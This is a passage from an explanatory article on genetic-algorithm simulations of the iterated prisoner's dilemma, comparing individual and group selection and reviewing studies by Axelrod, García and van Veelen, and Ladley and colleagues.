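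In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, substantially more than tit for tat's 428. These strategies defected on the first move and sometimes on the second, and used the opponent's response to find out whether they could exploit it. If not, they made up for the defection and settled into cooperation. They gained against one of the eight opponents but lost some cooperation with two others. No program in the tournament had managed this, but Axelrod doubted that the strategies would do well elsewhere. If the opponents could evolve too, the exploited one would become rare and the advantage would disappear.

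To test the value of crossover, Axelrod did another 40 runs in which each offspring had a single parent and only mutation could change it. Most populations again reached the level of tit for tat, but only 5 of the 40 did substantially better, compared with 11 with crossover. This is weak evidence that crossover helps, because the difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-tailed test, which assumes beforehand that crossover can't do harm.

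The populations that stopped at the level of tit for tat were stuck there because an opening defection loses points unless the player can already make good use of what it learns from the response. A single mutation rarely produces both the defection and that ability. Axelrod found better strategies only because he repeated the run many times.

### Strategies that evolve against each other

Axelrod also did ten runs without fixed opponents, in which each of the 20 strategies played the other 19. Cooperation fell at first because random strategies respond poorly to their partners' moves, and the best play against an unresponsive partner is to defect every time. As defectors spread, they met one another more often and everyone's scores dropped. After 10 or 20 generations the trend reversed because some players had begun to reciprocate.

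Two reciprocators in a population of 20 are enough to outscore the defectors. In 151-round games, a lone tit-for-tat player among 19 players who always defect scores 2,850 points, slightly less than each defector's 2,873. With two tit-for-tat players and 18 defectors, each tit-for-tat player scores 3,153 and each defector scores 2,877.

The economist John Miller, in *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), replaced the table of replies with a finite automaton, in which each state specifies a move and the next state for either move by the partner. Each of Miller's automata had 16 states and was encoded in 148 bits: four for the starting state, and nine for each state's move and its two successors. Unlike a strategy that remembers only three rounds, an automaton can, for example, punish a single defection for the rest of the game.

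Each of Miller's players played 150 rounds against every other player and against a copy of itself. *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock, 1994) reports that average scores fell while defectors eliminated naive cooperators, then recovered as players evolved that could cooperate with one another and punish defection. *Twenty Years on* (Hoffmann, 2000), a review of the work that followed Axelrod's, reports that about 70 percent of the traits in the final evolved strategies answered defection with defection, and about 44 percent answered cooperation with cooperation. Only 3 percent locked a player into one kind of behaviour for the rest of a game.

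Smucker and colleagues point out that Axelrod's populations often settled on a strategy that defected first and then cooperated with players who had done the same. This opening works as a password, though it loses a few points per game. The strategy responds to players who open differently with tit for tat or constant defection. Smucker and colleagues saw similar "handshakes" in their own runs. Selection on individual scores can therefore produce groups of a sort, whose members recognize each other by how they play.

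### Why cooperation breaks down

When everyone in a population cooperates, no one has to respond to a defection. Mutations that change how players would respond don't affect scores, so selection cannot remove them. For example, an unconditional cooperator is one mutation away from tit for tat and earns the same score among cooperators. The problem is larger with longer strings. If Axelrod's players assumed a cooperative past and always cooperated, they would use only one of their 64 replies, and the other 63 could mutate without affecting scores.

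The number of unconditional cooperators then rises and falls by chance, which biologists call drift. In a ten-round game with the usual payoffs, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 percent of the population. In very long games the threshold is about half.

The defectors first spread at the expense of the unconditional cooperators. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, tit for tat outscores always defect if it makes up more than 6 percent of the population, so cooperation can return quickly. If drift has nearly eliminated tit for tat, the population may keep defecting for a long time.

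Hourigan and Eck observed this drift in *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2004). They evolved a population of 100 automata with 20 states each, and every automaton played 100 rounds against each of the others. Averaged over 100 trials, cooperation fell during the first 50 generations and then rose to about 450,000 mutually cooperative rounds per generation out of a possible 495,000.

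A single trial of 5,000 generations was much less steady. Hourigan and Eck found that the share of "nice" players, Axelrod's term for those who are never the first to defect, kept swinging between nearly none and nearly all. They also tested whether each player retaliated when a cooperative partner suddenly defected. When almost all players were nice, retaliation was sometimes common and sometimes had drifted away without any visible change in behaviour.

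Hourigan and Eck then turned 15 percent of the population into unconditional defectors in every generation. Players who failed to retaliate now lost points, and after about 1,685 generations the share of nice players settled near 85 percent, the highest possible. In some other trials niceness never appeared, probably because no strategy in the population was close enough to being nice.

Mistakes have a similar effect to imposed defectors, since an accidental defection reveals how a partner responds. Hoffmann cites simulations in which cooperation and defection stopped alternating once players made errors, and notes that Miller's populations had fewer unused traits when players sometimes misread a partner's move. Misreading 5 percent of moves lowered cooperation in Miller's populations without bringing back defectors. Errors hurt tit for tat, because when two tit for tat players meet, one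 mistake sets off a long series of alternating defections. More forgiving strategies do better in noisy games.

### Every equilibrium has a way out

In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) explain why such breakdowns are a general feature of the game. They start with the Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no other strategy earns more against it than it earns against itself. If games are long enough, always defect, tit for tat and infinitely many other strategies qualify.

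A Nash equilibrium can still admit a neutral mutant, one that does exactly as well as the strategy everyone else is playing. García and van Veelen call it an indirect invasion when a neutral mutant spreads by drift and lets in a third strategy that could not have invaded by itself. For example, unconditional cooperation can spread by drift in a population playing tit for tat, and defection can then invade. García and van Veelen prove that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be invaded indirectly, whatever strategies the players can use.

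A population can also move from defection to cooperation. In a population that always defects, a player who defects first and then copies its partner is a neutral mutant, because nobody ever cooperates first. Suppose this mutant spreads by drift, and then a newcomer appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner after that. The newcomer loses the first two rounds against constant defectors, but it and the copiers both cooperate from the second round on. With the usual payoffs and ten rounds, the newcomer earns 27 points from a copier and 8 from a constant defector, while the residents earn 10 from each other. The newcomer can therefore invade if copiers make up more than about 11 percent of the population.

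García and van Veelen tested the theory with automata that could grow to any size. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect one of its transitions. They did not include crossover and did not expect it to change the pattern. Players met in random pairs for an average of four rounds. Populations of 512 and 1,024 swung between cooperation and defection, and large populations spent almost all their time at or near Nash equilibria. In an earlier study, they found that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 percent of departures from equilibrium in populations larger than 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000.

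Since the result covers every possible strategy, smarter players with longer memories would not escape these swings. García and van Veelen conclude that how new strategies arise matters more for the level of cooperation than how sophisticated they are. They inferred this from the theory rather than measuring it, since all the runs in their 2018 paper used one mutation rate, one in 10,000. The theorem also does not predict how long a population stays cooperative. A population that cooperates for 5,000 generations and defects for 50 has the same kind of instability as one that does the reverse.

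### How much mutation is best

The mutation rate strongly affects how long each phase lasts. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) varied it in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, using a population of 100 players of a repeated donation game. In each generation a player either adopted a random new strategy, with probability u, or compared its payoff with another player's and was more likely to copy the other player if that player had earned more. The process has no crossover but otherwise resembles a genetic algorithm that selects individuals.

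When mutations were extremely rare, cooperation stayed low unless the benefit was at least twice the cost. With a mutation rate u between 0.01 and 0.03, cooperation was high even at much lower benefit-to-cost ratios. At u = 1, every strategy is random and half of all moves are cooperative. As u falls, cooperation drops almost to zero, jumps to nearly 100 percent at about u = 0.1, and falls back towards zero at about u = 0.0001. The values of u at which these changes happen depend on the payoffs and the population size.

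Tkadlec and colleagues explained the effect using three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit for tat, which cooperates after cooperation and forgives 10 percent of defections. With b = 1 and c = 0.7, generous tit for tat outscores always defect only if it makes up more than about 26 percent of the population. A steady supply of mutants makes it more likely to pass that threshold by chance.

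Mutation also protects cooperation afterwards, because it keeps producing defectors. An unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 per round to a defector, while a generous tit-for-tat player loses only 0.07, so selection removes the unconditional cooperators that would otherwise spread by drift. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced always cooperate with a second copy of always defect, cooperation was high at every low mutation rate, which confirms that unconditional cooperators had made cooperation vulnerable. The 15 percent of defectors that Hourigan and Eck imposed protected cooperation in the same way.

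Other simulations gave the opposite result. Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, put 1,024 players on a grid or a random network, where each played with four neighbours. A player's probability of cooperating depended on what it remembered of its neighbours' behaviour, weighted by numbers in its genes. A mutation flipped one bit. Over 500,000 generations, players with some memory cooperated most at low mutation rates and less as mutation increased. Cooperation almost disappeared when every newborn carried a mutation. Hoffmann likewise reports that higher mutation rates in a genetic algorithm help neutral invaders spread.

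These findings conflict less than they seem to. Cardoso and colleagues also found that without mutation, the final level of cooperation varied widely with the starting conditions, whereas with a mutation probability of 0.05, every run with a memory of one round reached high cooperation. In both studies, a little mutation helped cooperation and too much made it collapse. The studies clearly disagree only about very rare mutation, which was enough for cooperation on the network but not in the well-mixed population. On a network, players interact with their neighbours and offspring settle nearby, so cooperators tend to meet cooperators and mutation helps less.

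The mutation rates are also hard to compare. Tkadlec and colleagues replaced a player's whole strategy with a random one, while Cardoso and colleagues changed one bit of one weight. Axelrod's rate of half a mutation per string is much higher than 0.01, but it amounts to about 0.007 per bit, and most of the bits it changed had no effect on how a cooperative population played. The important rate is how often mutation produces players who behave differently, especially players who defect.

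### Subpopulations that exchange players

All the populations so far, except those on networks, mixed freely. A genetic algorithm can also divide a population into parts that evolve separately and sometimes exchange players. Selection still acts on individual scores, but the parts can come to differ.

*Darwin's Continent Cycle Theory and Its Simulation by the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mühlenbein, 1991) used a genetic algorithm to test Darwin's suggestion that evolution is most productive on a continent that repeatedly breaks up into islands and joins together again. The algorithm evolved 50 strategies, each encoded in 20 bits, that took the last two rounds into account. Every 20 generations the population either split into ten islands or merged again. Players chose mates from their own neighbourhood, and each offspring replaced its parent.

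When all players defected at the start, the population that split and merged reached cooperation before freely mixing populations and a ring in which each player had four neighbours. This happened in all ten runs, and the winning strategies resembled tit for tat. When the starting strategies were random, however, the population that split and merged reached cooperation late, and a freely mixing population of 500 got there first.

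In another test, five defectors started on one island and 45 unconditional cooperators on the others. Nothing happened for 20 generations. When the islands merged, defection quickly took over, but after two more cycles the population was cooperating again. In a large population that always mixed freely, defection persisted.

Hourigan and Eck arranged 12 separate populations in a ring, each with 15 percent imposed defectors. Without migration, some populations became nice within 1,000 generations and others never did. When a small number of players could move to neighbouring populations, one population became stable at generation 80 and its neighbours followed soon after. Niceness then spread both ways around the ring and reached the last population at generation 800. They ran only one trial with migration and one without, so luck may have affected the speed of the spread.

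The stable populations held out even though players from uncooperative neighbours kept arriving, because a few defectors can't end cooperation where retaliation is common. In a population of 100 that plays 100 rounds per pair, a single defector among 99 tit-for-tat players scores 10,296, while each of the others scores more than 29,000. Even two tit-for-tat players who arrive among 98 defectors outscore them, by 10,002 to 9,908, so a few migrants can start cooperation in a defecting population.

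None of this required groups to reproduce. In Mühlenbein's program each offspring took its own parent's place, so an island of cooperators left no more offspring than an island of defectors, and the between-group term of the Price equation was zero during the island phase. Separation helped because chance could bring enough reciprocators together on a small island for them to do well. Letting the more successful groups replace the others also favours cooperation.

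### How much depends on the program

The encoding affects which strategies evolution is likely to find. With three-bit strings, a random starting population contains on average twice as many unconditional cooperators, and twice as many unconditional defectors, as tit-for-tat players. Mühlenbein described the same bias in a six-bit encoding, where 12 of the 64 strings always cooperate. Two of these strings can differ in four bits, while a string that always cooperates can differ from one that always defects in only one bit. Crossing an unconditional cooperator with an unconditional defector produces a strategy unlike either parent 60 percent of the time. Mühlenbein thought this form of crossover was too disruptive to be a good model of inheritance.

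Some traits evolve by accident. The six bits in Axelrod's strings that describe an imaginary past became fixed early in nearly every run, but at different values in different runs. The rest of the string then evolved to suit whichever past had become fixed. A trait shared by a whole population is therefore not necessarily useful.

Small changes to the selection rule can reverse the result. When Mühlenbein let an offspring replace its parent only if it beat the parent in a repeated game, the ring population always ended in defection, because a player that always defects never loses a direct contest. He then had both parents and their two offspring play a tournament, with the winner taking the parent's place, and the population settled on cooperation. Both rules use individual scores, but strategies like tit for tat can succeed only under the second, which rewards a high total score rather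 than outscoring an opponent.

The programmer can also reward cooperation explicitly, as Finocchiaro and Mathias did in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a genetic algorithm that optimized for mutual cooperation. This may produce good players, but it cannot explain why cooperation would evolve among players selected only for their own payoffs.

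Simulations like these show that cooperation can evolve under individual selection, and they can help identify what makes it break down, because an experimenter can add defectors or remove a strategy and see what changes. They are a much poorer guide to how much cooperation to expect in general. Smucker and colleagues note that Axelrod and Miller made cooperation easy by having every pair play about 150 rounds in a small population. With games that long, individual selection alone can bring cooperation close to its maximum, which leaves group selection little to improve. Comparing the two requires games short enough that individual selection has difficulty producing cooperation, and runs long enough to include the breakdowns.

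## A genetic algorithm run both ways: selecting individuals and selecting groups

Ladley, Wilkinson and Young (2015), in *The impact of individual versus group rewards on work group performance*, ran the same genetic algorithm once selecting individuals and once selecting groups. They wanted to know whether firms should reward employees for their own results or for their team's. They used the algorithm only as a tool to find which behaviour each reward rule would favour in the long run. The algorithm is described in drafts from 2011 and 2013.

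### Two ways to fill the next generation

Both versions start with 64 random strategies in 8 groups of 8. Each player plays a 200-round game with each of its seven group-mates and no one else. Each strategy has 11 bits. The first three are the assumed moves, oldest to newest, and the other eight are the replies to the histories DDD, DDC, DCD, DCC, CDD, CDC, CCD and CCC, in that order. C is cooperation, D is defection, and the most recent move in each history comes last.

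Tit for tat is 111 01010101. The string 111 01111111 is a more patient strategy that defects only after three defections in a row. A partner can exploit it by repeatedly defecting twice and then cooperating once.

After the games, the program replaces half of the population.

| Step | Individual selection | Group selection |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Each player's total over its seven games | The sum of all eight members' totals |
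| Copy | The 32 highest-scoring players | The 4 highest-scoring groups, with all their members |
| Build 32 new strategies | Cross random pairs of the 32 copied players | Cross random pairs of members of the 4 copied groups, whatever their own scores |
| Mutate | Flip one bit in a new strategy, with a probability of 5% | The same |
| Form groups | Assign all 64 players to groups at random | Keep the copied groups together and put the new strategies in four new groups |

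On average, about 1.6 of the 32 new strategies mutate each generation. Under group selection, all the mutants are in the four new groups, so the copied groups stay unchanged. Under individual selection, a mutant can end up in any group.

The members of the four new groups come from a common pool of parents, not from particular winning groups, so a successful mix of strategies survives only by copying. Crossover can produce a better mix only by chance.

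Copying a group also preserves its total score. Players never make mistakes or choose at random, so two given strategies always play the same game. A copied group loses its place only to a new group that does at least as well, so the best group total never falls from one generation to the next. Individual selection doesn't guarantee this, because a copied player gets seven new group-mates and may score much worse with them. Ladley and colleagues found that average payoffs generally varied more under individual selection, and attributed this to the changing group-mates.

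Each run lasted 1,000 generations. The 2011 draft averages results over 100 runs, and the 2013 draft over 1,000. Ladley and colleagues treated a run as converged once payoffs were constant on average, which typically took about 100 generations. A constant average over many runs can hide large swings within each run, such as the cycles of cooperation and defection that García and van Veelen found under individual selection.

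### One defector among cooperators

The prisoner's dilemma in the 2011 draft gives 4 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for cooperating with a defector, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 2 for mutual defection. This is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 2 points added to every payoff. Its b/c ratio of 3 is above the 2.33 required in Traulsen and Nowak's model for eight groups of eight.

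If all 64 players cooperate and a mutation turns one of them into a constant defector, the defector's success depends on whether its group-mates retaliate.

| Group of eight | Defector's score | Score of each other member | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cooperators | | 5,600 | 44,800 |
| A defector and seven who always cooperate | 7,000 | 5,000 | 42,000 |
| A defector and seven who play tit for tat | 2,821 | 5,199 | 39,214 |

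In a group with seven unconditional cooperators, the defector has the highest score in the population, but the group has the lowest total. Group selection therefore eliminates the whole group. Individual selection copies the defector and eliminates the seven cooperators, who have the lowest scores.

The defector is also a parent of, on average, two of the 32 new strategies. Whether such a child keeps defecting against cooperators depends on its reply to CCC, the last bit of the string, which comes from the defector half the time. The number of defectors therefore roughly doubles each generation, and they could make up half the population in about five generations.

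By then the groups contain different numbers of defectors. Suppose two groups have two defectors each, one has three, two have four, one has five and two have six. That makes 32 defectors and 32 unconditional cooperators.

| Defectors in the group | Number of groups | Each defector's score | Each cooperator's score | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6,400 | 4,400 | 39,200 |
| 3 | 1 | 5,800 | 3,800 | 36,400 |
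| 4 | 2 | 5,200 | 3,200 | 33,600 |
| 5 | 1 | 4,600 | 2,600 | 30,800 |
| 6 | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 28,000 |

Within any group, a defector outscores a cooperator by 2,000 points. Each defector also lowers the group total by 2,800.

Group selection copies the groups with two or three defectors and one of the groups with four. These groups contain 21 cooperators and 11 defectors, who are free riders, so cooperators rise from 50 percent of the population to 66 percent of the parents. Individual selection copies the 20 defectors in groups with five or fewer defectors and the 12 cooperators in groups with only two, so cooperators make up 38 percent of the parents.

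### Why retaliation does not settle the matter

Against tit for tat, the defector earns 5 points in the first round of each game and 2 in each of the other 199. Its total of 2,821 is the lowest in the population, so individual selection eliminates it immediately. Because retaliation works so well in 200-round games, one might expect the two kinds of selection to give similar results.

However, unconditional cooperators can replace tit for tat by drift, and random grouping can then put a defector in a group with many of them. A lone defector needs more than 5,600 points to be among the best 32. It earns 1,000 from each unconditional cooperator and 403 from each tit-for-tat player, so it needs at least five unconditional cooperators among its seven group-mates. The chance of this is about 3 percent when unconditional cooperators make up 30 percent of the population, 23 percent when they make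 up 50 percent, and 65 percent when they make up 70 percent.

Ladley and colleagues similarly argue that strategies able to tell cooperators from defectors may limit an invasion, but that random grouping lets a small percentage of defectors do well and persist.

Drift matters much less under group selection. If the population contains at least four fully cooperative groups, a mutant that defects can appear only in a new group. Its defection lowers that group's total, so the next round of selection removes the whole group, even if no member retaliates. Groups of unconditional cooperators can therefore survive indefinitely.

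### Games in which a group needs low scorers

The 2011 draft compares the prisoner's dilemma with two versions of Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In Chicken, a player's best move is the opposite of the one they expect from their partner. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1 point and defecting earns nothing.

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
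|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Weak Chicken | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Strong Chicken | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A cooperator and a defector together earn 6 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, 8 in Weak Chicken and 11 in Strong Chicken. Two cooperators together earn 8 in all three games. If each member of a group of eight either always cooperates or always defects, the group's total per round depends on the number of defectors as follows.

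| Defectors in the group | Prisoner's dilemma | Weak Chicken | Strong Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 224 | 224 | 224 |
| 1 | 210 | 224 | 245 |
| 2 | 196 | 216 | 252 |
| 3 | 182 | 200 | 245 |
| 4 | 168 | 176 | 224 |
| 6 | 140 | 104 | 140 |
| 8 | 112 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, every defector lowers the group's total score, but in Weak Chicken the first defector leaves it unchanged. The defector gets 49 points per round and each of its seven group-mates gets 25 instead of 28, so group selection does not favor a group of eight cooperators over a group with one defector.

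In Strong Chicken, a group earns its highest total with six cooperators and two defectors. Each defector then earns 60 points per round, while each cooperator earns 22, less than the 28 that everyone would earn if all eight cooperated.

Individual selection removes many of those six cooperators. Suppose all eight groups have this ideal mix, so the population contains 48 cooperators and 16 defectors. The best 32 players are all 16 defectors and 16 of the cooperators, so defectors make up 50 percent of the parents, compared with 25 percent of the population. If the offspring play like their parents and are assigned to groups at random, the average group total falls from 252 to about 212 per round. Under group selection, the eight groups tie, and the four copied groups keep their low-scoring cooperators.

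With moves fixed in this way, defectors do better than cooperators in a large, randomly mixed population until only one player in seven cooperates. The average payoff is then 1.4 per round, compared with 4.5 in the ideal group. Real strategies can respond to defection, so cooperation need not fall that low.

The group would do better still if the two players in every pair took turns defecting, with one cooperating whenever the other defected. Each pair would then earn 11 points every round, and the group would total 308. Neill's *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma* studies a variant of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which alternating who defects also gives the highest total. Two players with identical strings can never take turns, because they always make the same move. A group of eight identical players therefore cannot earn more than 224 in Strong Chicken.

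Two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting when one opens with cooperation and the other with defection. This lowers both players' scores in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Strong Chicken they average 5.5 each, compared with 4 for steady cooperation. A group with six tit-for-tat players who open with cooperation and two who open with defection also totals 252 per round. The six earn 31 each and the two earn 33 each, so nobody sacrifices anything. The interests of individuals and groups nearly coincide here, because if a third player opened with defection, both that player's score and the group's total would fall.

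Browning and Colman (2007), in *Evolution of coordinated alternating reciprocity in repeated dyadic games*, applied a genetic algorithm with crossover and mutation to four repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the algorithm produced mutual cooperation through symmetric reciprocity, in which both players behave alike.

### Results for the three games

Ladley and colleagues found that group selection gave a higher average payoff than individual selection in all three games. As they note, this is expected, because group selection rewards a group's total payoff.

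They were more surprised that group selection also produced the highest-scoring individuals in all three games. Individual selection can fall short even though it picks the highest scorers in every generation, because a player's score depends on its opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector earns 7,000 points among seven unconditional cooperators and 2,800 among seven other defectors. Copying a successful defector also increases the number of defectors that the copies will meet.

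In Strong Chicken, the gap between the best and worst individuals was wide under group selection. This fits the ideal group of six cooperators and two defectors better than it fits turn-taking, which would have given everyone similar scores. The high score of the best individual also partly reflects this inequality within groups, because the best of 64 scores tends to be higher when scores are more spread out, even if the average is the same.

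Group selection had an advantage in the prisoner's dilemma even in games of 200 rounds, and Ladley and colleagues found that changing the number of rounds had no effect on their results. Drift and random grouping are more likely reasons for the poorer performance of individual selection than any difficulty in making reciprocity beneficial.

Changing the population size or the length of memory made no qualitative difference either. Group size had a small effect, mainly in groups of two, where each player has only one partner. Ladley and colleagues say that the population then behaves like one large group.

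Only group selection keeps groups together, so these results alone cannot show how much of the difference comes from the scoring. The 2013 draft mixes the rules to vary scoring and grouping separately, and it covers a much wider range of games.

### The strategies that evolved

No single strategy took over under either kind of selection, because different strings can produce the same play. Ladley and colleagues therefore counted how often each bit was set to cooperation in the last generation.

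| Part of the string | Group selection | Individual selection |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed move three rounds back | 61.9% | 54.1% |
| Assumed move two rounds back | 83.3% | 56.1% |
| Assumed last move | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| Reply to DDD | 55.5% | 30.8% |
| Reply to DDC | 58.0% | 26.4% |
| Reply to DCD | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| Reply to DCC | 84.1% | 67.0% |
| Reply to CDD | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Reply to CDC | 55.6% | 71.9% |
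| Reply to CCD | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Reply to CCC | 98.9% | 77.6% |

The last row shows the clearest difference. Under group selection, almost every player kept cooperating after three cooperative moves. Under individual selection, 22 percent would have defected. Some of these players may have come from runs in which cooperation had broken down by generation 1,000.

Ladley and colleagues concluded that group selection produces players who "think" and "act" more nicely than individual selection does. These players more often assume a cooperative past, and more often cooperate after three defections in a row, which can prevent endless mutual defection. They are also more forgiving when a partner cooperates after two defections. Ladley and colleagues considered them provocable as well, because they retaliate after DCD and CDD about as often as individually selected players do. The researchers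 compared this combination with the traits that Axelrod found in successful strategies.

Drift explains much of the table more simply, since bits that never affect play stay on average near 50 percent, where they began in the random starting strings. Ladley and colleagues use this to explain the group-selected replies to DCD and CDD. But six of the eight replies under group selection are between 48 and 58 percent, including the supposedly forgiving ones to DDD and DDC. The two exceptions are the replies to CCC and DCC, which a cooperative group uses. Most players start by assuming cooperation in the previous two rounds, so their opening move is a reply to one of these histories.

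On this reading, individual selection caused the difference between 55.5 and 30.8 percent. Where defectors keep appearing, selection removes players who cooperate with them. Group selection put less pressure on the reply because its cooperative groups rarely encountered three defections in a row. Individually selected players also cooperated more often after both CDC and CCD, which is evidence against a general rule that group selection makes players nicer.

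The group-selected players would be easier to exploit. From the fourth round of every game, a constant defector's opponent responds to the history DDD. With payoffs of 4, 1, 5 and 2, the defector would earn about 3.7 points per round from an average group-selected player and 2.9 from an average individually selected one. Group selection protects cooperators by eliminating groups that contain defectors, so they would have little protection if it stopped.

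Another problem with the table is that at least one draft appears to describe its origin wrongly. The 2011 draft presents these percentages as results from its own simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 1, 5 and 2. The 2013 draft gives the same 22 percentages for payoffs of 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. No change of scale turns one game into the other, and separate runs of a random process would not agree to the last decimal.

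This also makes it hard to judge small differences. If all the players in each run end up with the same value for an unused bit, averages over 100 runs will often differ from 50 percent by 5 points or more by chance. With 1,000 runs, the 58.0 percent for DDC would be too far from 50 to be chance, and would suggest weak selection for forgiveness.

### Self-sacrificers and free riders

Ladley and colleagues argue that a low score does not identify people who contribute nothing, in reply to the common objection that group rewards also reward such people. They introduced the term self-sacrificer for a player whose low score enables others, and the group as a whole, to do better. In the University of Sydney's *End of year individual bonuses found to be counter productive* (2015), Wilkinson describes low performers as "integral to the functioning of the group as a whole".

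Low scorers raise the total payoff in some groups but not in others. In the ideal Strong Chicken group, each cooperator earns 4,400 points over 200 rounds and each defector earns 12,000. If one cooperator becomes a defector, the group total drops from 50,400 to 49,000. In the prisoner's dilemma group with seven tit-for-tat players, the lowest scorer is the constant defector, with 2,821 points. If it switches to tit for tat, the group total rises from 39,214 to 44,800.

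In a simulation, the same comparison can distinguish the two by changing one player's strategy and seeing what happens to the group's total. Ladley and colleagues note that this is much harder in a real firm, where nobody can trace a team's results to separate contributions. They suggest the example of a university department, which may gain if some staff take on more administration so that others can publish more.

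A firm could also compensate its self-sacrificing members, which the genetic algorithm does not do. If the ideal Strong Chicken group shared its points equally, each member would get 31.5 per round, more than the 28 from universal cooperation, so a cooperator would lose nothing by belonging to the group.

In BusinessTech's *End of year bonuses may bring out the worst in people* (2015), Ladley, Wilkinson and Young compare the self-sacrificer to a colleague who helps everyone else while their own work suffers, and say that such people deserve more research. The simulation provides no direct evidence about them, because each player plays the string it inherited and cannot respond to a reward by working harder or helping more. Evidence on pay has to come from studies of people. Ladley later co-wrote a systematic review of such studies, which, according to the University of Leicester, found that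 collective performance pay does better than individual bonuses.

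## Which games favour group selection: results across 14,641 payoff tables

Ladley and colleagues also ran their comparison on every game whose four payoffs are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 1. Each payoff can take 11 values, so there are 11⁴ = 14,641 games. In 2013 they reported that group selection produced the better groups in many more games than individual selection did, and that the two did equally well in a large number of games. Their 2011 and 2013 drafts differ on which games individual selection does better in.

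### What the survey covers

Below, CC, CD, DC and DD are a player's payoffs per round, with the player's own move first, so CD is the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

Game theorists often classify games only by how each player ranks the outcomes. Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer counted 78 different two-player, two-move games this way, or 726 if players may be indifferent between outcomes. Ladley and colleagues needed numerical payoffs because a player's score is the total over 1,400 rounds, so a large gain in a few rounds can outweigh small losses in the rest.

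The grid includes each of the 24 possible orders of four different payoffs 330 times, so 330 of the 14,641 games are prisoner's dilemmas. The remaining 6,721 games contain at least one tie. Both players always face the same payoff table, so the grid excludes games between unequal partners.

Many of these games are equivalent for the algorithm. Swapping the names "cooperate" and "defect" changes nothing because the starting strings are random, and counting each swapped pair once leaves 7,381 games. Adding 0.1 to all four payoffs doesn't change any ranking of players or groups either. The share of the grid on which each scheme does better therefore depends on how the grid is built, and is not an estimate of how often such situations occur in life.

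The published maps show the games with CC = 0.5, and Ladley and colleagues say that other values gave similar maps. A map marks a winner wherever a statistical test found a difference at the 1 percent level, however small. About one in a hundred games with no real difference would get a mark by chance.

### Where group selection does better

The table gives one game of each kind. The best mix is for a group of eight in which each player repeats a single move throughout, and the totals are per round.

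| Kind of game | CC | CD | DC | DD | Best mix for the group | Better groups under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma, mutual cooperation best | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | All cooperate (28) | Group selection |
| Unlike moves best, unequal pay | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | One or two defect (29.4) | Group selection |
| Mirrored dilemma | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | All defect (44.8) | Group selection |
| No conflict | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | All cooperate (28) | No difference |
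| Unlike moves best, equal pay | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Three defect (40.6) | The drafts disagree |
| Coordination | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | All cooperate (28) | Individual selection (2013 draft) |

The dilemmas in which mutual cooperation is best for the group are roughly those where DD is at most 0.4, DC is at least 0.5, and CD and DC add up to less than 1. With the payoffs in the table, a lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 4.9 per round instead of 3.5 and lowers its group's total from 28 to 26.6. As before, individual selection keeps the defector and group selection removes its group.

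A game can favour group selection even when defecting never scores more than cooperating against the same opponent. Ladley and colleagues give the example of CC = 0.5, CD = 0.4, DC = 0.5 and DD = 0. A lone defector scores 3.5, the same as players in fully cooperative groups, while its seven group-mates score 3.4. They wrote that the defector scores highest in the population, but it ties with 56 others. Because of the tie, the defector can survive individual selection, which certainly discards its seven group-mates. Group selection discards the defector's whole group, which totals 27.3 against 28 for each cooperative group.

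Where CD and DC add up to more than 1 and DD is at most 0.5, a pair does best when one player cooperates and the other defects, as in Strong Chicken. In the table's example, each cooperator in a group with two defectors earns 3.3 and each defector earns 4.8. Under random grouping, cooperating and defecting give equal payoffs when four players in seven cooperate. The average payoff per game is then 0.46, compared with 0.5 when everyone cooperates and 0.525 in the best groups.

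Stable groups have an advantage here that they lack in models where selection within groups never stops. Cooney's (2019) *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* showed that in Chicken-type games, as he had found for the prisoner's dilemma, the population's average payoff in the steady state cannot exceed that of a fully cooperative group, which is 0.5 in this example. Group competition improves on the outcome of individual selection only if its strength, λ, exceeds 7θ, where θ measures how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. Ladley and colleagues copy a winning group with its low scorers included, so a group averaging 0.525 can survive unchanged.

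The mirrored dilemmas are ordinary dilemmas with the names of the moves swapped. In the table's example, a player earns more by "cooperating" whatever the partner does, but everyone earns 0.8 if all "defect" and only 0.5 if all "cooperate". Group selection promotes whichever move raises the group's total, so it favours defection here and cooperation in the original game.

### Where the choice makes no difference

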